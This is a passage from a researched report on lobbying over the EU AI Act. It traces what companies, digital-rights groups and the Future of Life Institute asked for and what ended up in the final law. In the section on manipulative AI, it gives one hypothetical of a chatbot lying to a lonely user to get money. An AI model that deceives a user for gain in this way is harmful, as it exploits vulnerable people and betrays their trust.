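After the Parliament adopted its position, companies sent national governments proposed wording for the final law. Meta's document was 134 pages long and copied the format of the table that negotiators work from, which sets out each institution's version and has a last column for the agreed draft. Meta used that column for "Meta's suggestion" and gave reasons for its changes to dozens of articles. An official who agreed with a change could have used the wording unchanged. Corporate Europe Observatory, which obtained the company papers from the Swedish government, says campaigners could hardly match this level of detail.

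Microsoft welcomed the Parliament's approach as "more targeted" than the Council's, but wanted to delete the references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. In a paper dated 13 October 2023, it asked for duties to apply only to the most capable foundation models. A plan for separate tiers of models became public four days later. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. The dates support this, but don't show who told Microsoft.

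Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) gives the most developed technical argument. Google opposed using computing power to identify risky models. It pointed out that two models could use the same amount of computation in training while only one had carefully checked data and repeated safety tests, and that better training methods could make small models more capable. Google preferred to test what a model can do, which it compared to crash-testing cars, but acknowledged that established tests did not yet exist. It wanted binding rules only for high-risk uses and a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models.

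These companies got some of what they had asked for. The law reserved its heaviest duties for the most capable models, much as Microsoft had asked, but other developers still had to supply documentation. It also used computing power as a threshold, against Google's advice, and kept the duty to disclose copyrighted training data, which Google, Microsoft and Meta had all opposed.

Two European start-ups had unusual access to governments. France's Mistral AI was months old when its representatives dined with President Macron. Its lobbyist Cédric O had been France's digital minister until 2022. He helped start an open letter, signed by 150 European companies, against the Parliament's text. Germany's Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). Aleph Alpha's lobby papers called for rules on how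 AI models are used but not on the models themselves, and the German government adopted this position.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy called for codes of conduct without sanctions for foundation models, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). DOT Europe and other associations also objected to regulating the technology itself in a statement they published that month.

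Corporate Europe Observatory argues that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". Given their access to the French and German governments, the companies probably influenced them, but both countries also wanted AI industries of their own and so had reason to be receptive. The December deal kept binding duties, so the governments did not get everything they asked for. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable". When Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral in February 2024, Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying.

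### The code of practice and the Digital Omnibus

The final Act left much of the detail of its rules for general-purpose models to a code of practice, which helps providers comply with the law. Google had wanted such a code instead of binding duties on models. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting the code in September 2024, with comments from about 1,000 participants.

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported, from interviews and lobby papers, that technology companies had weakened the draft Code of Practice on general-purpose AI. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, Euronews) summarised their findings. Model developers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups, while campaigners, publishers and small firms mostly took part by voting on questions and comments online. A Commission spokesperson denied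 any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same opportunity to contribute. The code is voluntary, but it sets out how developers can meet their duties under the Act, which is a reason to consult them separately. The workshops still gave developers an opportunity that others lacked to argue their case. Industry wanted further changes, and Allied for Startups' *Industry Joint Statement on the Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI*, which 12 other organisations joined, called the draft unnecessarily complex and burdensome.

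Companies also sought changes to the Act itself. *Digital simplification package AI* (2025), by the digital industry trade association DIGITALEUROPE, proposed regulating AI in products such as medical equipment through those products' existing safety laws. In July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission declined to offer a general delay at that stage, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*.

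Four months later, the Commission proposed a delay for high-risk systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The AI amendment took effect in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for most listed uses, to December 2027, and by a year for AI in regulated products, to August 2028. The chief executives got a shorter delay than they had requested, and it did not cover the rules on general-purpose models, which already applied.

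Industry groups continued to lobby over the rest of the package, and in September 2026 they urged member states to reinstate "a clear, binding legal basis for AI development" (*Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

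## What digital-rights and AI-safety organisations campaigned for, and what they obtained

Campaigners published most of their demands, which can therefore be compared with the law. Digital-rights organisations wanted to ban some uses of AI and protect people affected by others. AI-safety organisations focused on developers of general-purpose AI. Both groups got more from the Parliament than from the final law.

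### The joint statement of November 2021

On 30 November 2021, seven months after the Commission proposed the Act, digital-rights organisations published a joint statement on how the Parliament and the Council should amend it. EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) counts 120 organisations, including EDRi, while the text in Amnesty International's *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* gives 114. Nine groups drafted the statement, among them Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, the European Disability Forum and PICUM, a network for the rights of undocumented migrants.

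The signatories wanted to ban biometric mass surveillance, which identifies people in public places by their faces or other physical features. They also wanted to ban emotion recognition and predictive policing, which uses AI to forecast crimes or who will commit them. Their other demands included protection for migrants and ways for people to complain about AI systems.

The Commission had placed most of the high-risk duties on providers. The signatories wanted deployers to have duties too, including assessing a system's impact on human rights, according to CADE's *Civil society groups urge EU to prioritise fundamental rights in AI regulation*. A provider can test a fraud-detection system's accuracy, but the welfare office that buys it decides whose benefits to investigate. This reasoning is close to the companies' argument that risk depends on use.

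The organisations pressed their demands in meetings with members and in further joint statements. On 30 June 2022 Benifei told the two lead committees that a fundamental rights impact assessment was "a crucial point that is missing in the Commission's proposal", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. The Socialists and Democrats and several other political groups supported the idea.

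Verfassungsblog's *One Act to Rule Them All* (2023), a legal commentary, concludes that the assessments would not have entered the Parliament's text without campaigns by EDRi's network. The European Center for Not-for-profit Law (ECNL), which belonged to the same coalition, wrote in *Hope on the horizon for digital civic space* that MEPs had "heard our arguments" for involving civil society in overseeing AI. The timing supports these claims, since campaigners asked for the assessments in 2021 and MEPs took them up within months. But centre-left MEPs may have wanted them anyway, and neither account identifies an MEP who changed position.

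### The votes on biometric surveillance

In early 2023 the Parliament's negotiators agreed on five bans covering biometric systems. Members from all seven political groups supported the deal, according to EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023). The deal included a total ban on live facial recognition in public. Police could still identify people from recordings, but only to prosecute serious crimes and with a judge's authorisation (Pingen, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*, 2023).

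The EPP tried to loosen the ban on live recognition. It lost a separate vote in the committees on 11 May and tried again in the plenary in June. Agence Europe reported that this surprised other members because the EPP had already obtained the exception for recordings. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member, defended the group's amendments as "extremely realistic" and said they would allow the technology only in very targeted situations, as the Commission had proposed. The EPP had narrowed its request since the start of the debate, according to Agence Europe, but the plenary rejected it on 14 June (Euronews, 2023).

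Those who wanted stricter rules also lost a vote that day, on a proposal to ban automated surveillance of people's behaviour in public. It failed by 277 votes to 306, with 38 abstentions, according to Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023). Breyer, then a Pirate Party member of the Parliament, supported the ban.

Migrants gained less than other groups. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now said the Parliament had "drawn a thick line between the haves and the have nots" because it did not ban the uses of AI in migration that campaigners had singled out. Her statement appeared in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Historic vote in the European Parliament*.

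### What survived the trilogues

In April 2024 the coalition compared the final law with its demands. Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) is a joint analysis by staff of EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and other groups. The main results were:

| Demand | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban live facial recognition in public | Full ban | Ban with exceptions for the police |
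| Ban facial recognition from recordings | Ban, except for serious crimes with a judge's authorisation | No ban, but some safeguards |
| Ban predictive policing | Ban | Partial ban |
| Ban emotion recognition | Ban in workplaces, education, policing and border control | Ban in workplaces and education |
| Require fundamental rights impact assessments | Duty for public and private deployers of high-risk systems | Duty mainly for public bodies and providers of public services |
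| Protect migrants | No ban on the main migration uses | No such ban, and less transparency for migration authorities |

The coalition said it had "successfully convinced" the EU institutions of the need for impact assessments, but doubted that the final version would prevent harm. Deployers must list the risks to people and say what they will do if those risks materialise, but the coalition points out that deployers have no explicit duty to judge whether a risk is acceptable or to prevent it. Late in the process, negotiators also removed the requirement to involve outside groups.

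The coalition also claimed credit for extending transparency duties to deployers. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, while private deployers generally do not have to. Police and migration authorities register less information, in a section closed to the public. A journalist could therefore look up a system used by a benefits office but not one used to assess asylum seekers.

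Campaigners also won requirements that high-risk systems be accessible to people with disabilities and that providers of general-purpose models document their energy consumption. People can complain to the authorities and, in some cases, demand an explanation of a decision. But the law does not apply to AI used solely for national security, and EU companies can still export systems that the EU bans.

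The coalition measured the Act against its own demands, which makes the losses stand out. The result looks better for campaigners when compared with the Commission's proposal, which required no fundamental rights impact assessments and did not ban emotion recognition at work or predictive policing. However, the final law's rules on live facial recognition were close to the Commission's original ones, with exceptions such as searching for missing people and preventing terrorist attacks, so the EPP got much of what it wanted six months after losing the plenary vote.

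National governments account for much of this pattern. In *The AI Act Roller Coaster*, Palmiotto (2024) used process tracing, which reconstructs a sequence of decisions to find the explanation that fits it best. She found that the Parliament strengthened protections overall, but the Council had the most decisive influence on law enforcement, migration and national security, where member states were reluctant to give up authority. The negotiations over impact assessments fit her findings. In July 2023 the Council's Spanish presidency was already asking governments whether they could accept the assessments with changes, according to Agence Europe's *Under ‘AI Act’, Council of the EU could accept European Parliament’s request*.

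Process tracing can show when a safeguard entered or left the text and which institution insisted on the change. Linking that change to a campaign requires more evidence, such as a member's notes or a draft that a campaigner supplied. Palmiotto's study gives a better explanation of why the Parliament's gains shrank than of where they came from.

Enforcement has also fallen short of what campaigners wanted. In March 2025 Hungary changed its law to permit live facial recognition against protesters, including people attending Budapest Pride. EDRi's *One year of the AI Act* (2025) argues that this breaches the Act and criticises EU lawmakers for not intervening. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that negotiators of the May 2026 Digital Omnibus deal rejected some of the most dangerous changes but weakened protections.

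### The Future of Life Institute in Brussels

The most prominent AI-safety organisation in the debate was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014. Its *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session with its EU team, gives two priorities for Europe: reducing the existential risk (the threat to humanity's survival) from increasingly powerful AI, and regulating autonomous weapons.

The Future of Life Institute began lobbying before the Commission published its proposal, with an open letter from European AI researchers and comments on an earlier policy paper. It published a position paper in August 2021, drawing on advice from researchers and think tanks, and a civil-society letter on general-purpose AI in October 2022. The institute's *Strengthening the European Union AI Act* lists both documents. It also ran a website and newsletter about the Act, which gave it a public role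 beyond its own campaign.

The Future of Life Institute's main argument, which the European DIGITAL SME Alliance also made, was that developers must fix flaws in their models because the firms that build on them often cannot. A firm can check a biased model's results, for instance, but cannot retrain it from scratch. A single flaw can also spread to thousands of products. The institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) makes this case against the proposal by France, Germany and Italy for voluntary codes. It accepts that firms using a model should deal with the risks of their own products, so the dispute with companies was over which duties developers must also have.

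The institute also argued that voluntary codes fail when compliance becomes inconvenient. It cited X, formerly Twitter, which left the EU's code of practice on disinformation, and the Commission could not stop it.

### The institute's trilogue proposals

The institute welcomed the Parliament's Article 28b but wanted to extend it. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) objected that the Parliament's definition of a foundation model might miss systems sold directly to users. By their reading, the definition covered OpenAI's GPT-4 but not, at the time, Anthropic's Claude. A developer could then avoid duties by refusing to let other companies build on its model. They wanted the same rules for all general-purpose AI.

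They also proposed "know your customer" checks, which banks use to detect financial crime. A developer would ask its business customers what they planned to do with a model and later check whether they were doing it. If it found a risk, it could require changes or withdraw access. Brakel and Uuk noted that Microsoft had proposed a version of these checks and that OpenAI favoured them. The final law did not include the checks.

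Their most demanding proposal was that an independent body certify general-purpose systems before release. Auditors would test the systems for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons, and refuse a certificate if the developer had not reduced the risks enough. The final law does not require this certification.

The institute had more success opposing the Council's exemption for developers who ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions. It wanted the exemption deleted, while OpenAI wanted it rewritten. The final law's duties for general-purpose models apply regardless of which uses the instructions exclude. The law's definition of systemic risk also covers harm to "society as a whole", a phrase that Brakel and Uuk wanted in the Act's rules on high-risk systems. By then many others, including the Parliament's negotiators, had called for stronger duties on developers, so these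 matches are weak evidence of the institute's separate effect.

### The ban on manipulative AI

The Commission proposed banning AI that used "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to distort behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. In a smaller request, the institute asked for the ban to cover other methods of manipulation too, and it published a paper on the subject. A chatbot that lies to a lonely user to get money, for instance, is manipulative but not subliminal, because the user can read every word.

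The Council's text of December 2022 still covered only subliminal techniques. The Parliament's position of June 2023 added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The final Act kept this addition and replaced physical or psychological harm with "significant harm", which can include financial loss.

The institute got the change it wanted through the Parliament, but the idea may have come from elsewhere. The Parliament's text refers to impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. That wording closely follows the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which suggests that the drafters drew on consumer law. They may have done so after hearing from the institute, from others or from nobody outside the Parliament.

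### Where the two camps worked together

Digital-rights and AI-safety organisations often asked for the same rules on general-purpose AI, though for different reasons. In April 2023, while members were negotiating the rules on foundation models, researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and elsewhere argued in a policy brief that general-purpose AI carries serious risks and that the Act must not exempt it. More than 50 organisations and individuals signed the brief, according to MediaWell. AI Now studies the power of technology companies, and its conclusion that "There is no AI without Big Tech" also appears in the work of Corporate Europe Observatory.

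The clearest alliance came near the end of the trilogues, when Avaaz, an online campaigning organisation, led a letter to the negotiators from 12 groups, including the Future of Life Institute and Corporate Europe Observatory. In *Big Tech companies are threatening the AI Act*, the signatories asked the negotiators to keep impact assessments for all public and private uses on the high-risk list, and not to rely on voluntary codes alone to regulate general-purpose AI. They accused companies of lobbying against both requests.

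Avaaz said that nearly 240,000 people supported the letter. It also cited its own poll, in which 89% of Spanish small and medium-sized firms developing or using AI supported impact assessments. The poll is weak evidence of business opinion across the EU because it came from a campaign group and covered only one country.

The negotiators kept binding duties for general-purpose models, as the signatories had asked. They required impact assessments mainly from public bodies and private firms providing public services, and from other firms only for a few uses, such as credit scoring. Most private employers that use AI to choose staff therefore do not have to carry one out.

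### The dispute over existential risk

Some digital-rights campaigners believe that warnings about human extinction help the companies they want regulated. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this argument for AlgorithmWatch in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. He compares AI executives with tobacco executives, who responded to evidence of harm by demanding more research. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention to future catastrophes, which makes discrimination and deepfakes seem less urgent and presents the companies as the only ones able to control their products.

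Kayser-Bril's main example is the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Elon Musk and other executives signed it, but none of them paused. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated a warning about extinction from another letter and then praised voluntary rules in the United States. Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen pushed to weaken the Act a few months later.

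The warnings did not necessarily cause the weakening. Governments had other reasons to want lighter rules, including the hope of building up their own AI companies. Kayser-Bril does not claim to have found a coordinated plan, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed the message worked.

His argument fits the executives better than it fits the Future of Life Institute, although the institute published the March letter. The institute had lobbied on the Act since 2021 and asked for stricter rules than the companies wanted. It opposed voluntary codes and called for outside certification. According to the institute's *Save the EU AI Act*, its president, Max Tegmark, warned in November 2023 of regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the rules meant for them.

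The institute also sees no need to choose between addressing present and future harms. Brakel and Uuk discuss disinformation and bias against minorities alongside the risk that AI could help people make biological weapons. In their view, the same duties on developers would reduce all of these.

A focus on extreme risks may have made it easier for lawmakers to justify applying the strictest duties only to developers of the most powerful models, if those models were seen as the main danger. Microsoft wanted this division and the final law adopted it, although the institute had asked for the full duties to apply to all general-purpose AI.

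### How members formed their views

A study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that the Parliament's narratives about AI stayed largely the same from 2020 to 2024, according to CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This weakens the charge that talk of extinction displaced other concerns in the Parliament, because its documents should then have changed after ChatGPT's release, and apparently they did not. The finding does not rule out lobbying on particular clauses, since members can describe AI in the same way for years and still change the rules they propose.

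The preliminary findings of Palaskas's *General-Purpose AI regulation* are that the Parliament's negotiators saw general-purpose AI as a systemic risk, wanted developers to be accountable for it, and drew on contributions from civil society and the Parliament's earlier resolutions on digital ethics. The study combines documents and a survey of people involved in the Act with interviews of MEPs, parliamentary staff, officials and civil-society representatives.

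These interviews are some of the most direct evidence that campaigners helped to shape the Parliament's approach, but members have reason to credit public-interest groups rather than companies, and campaigners have reason to credit themselves. Palaskas does not list company representatives among the groups interviewed, so the interviews are less likely to reveal what members took from industry. The earlier resolutions also suggest that some members favoured strict rules before the lobbying began. If so, campaigners may have supplied arguments and wording for a position those members already held.
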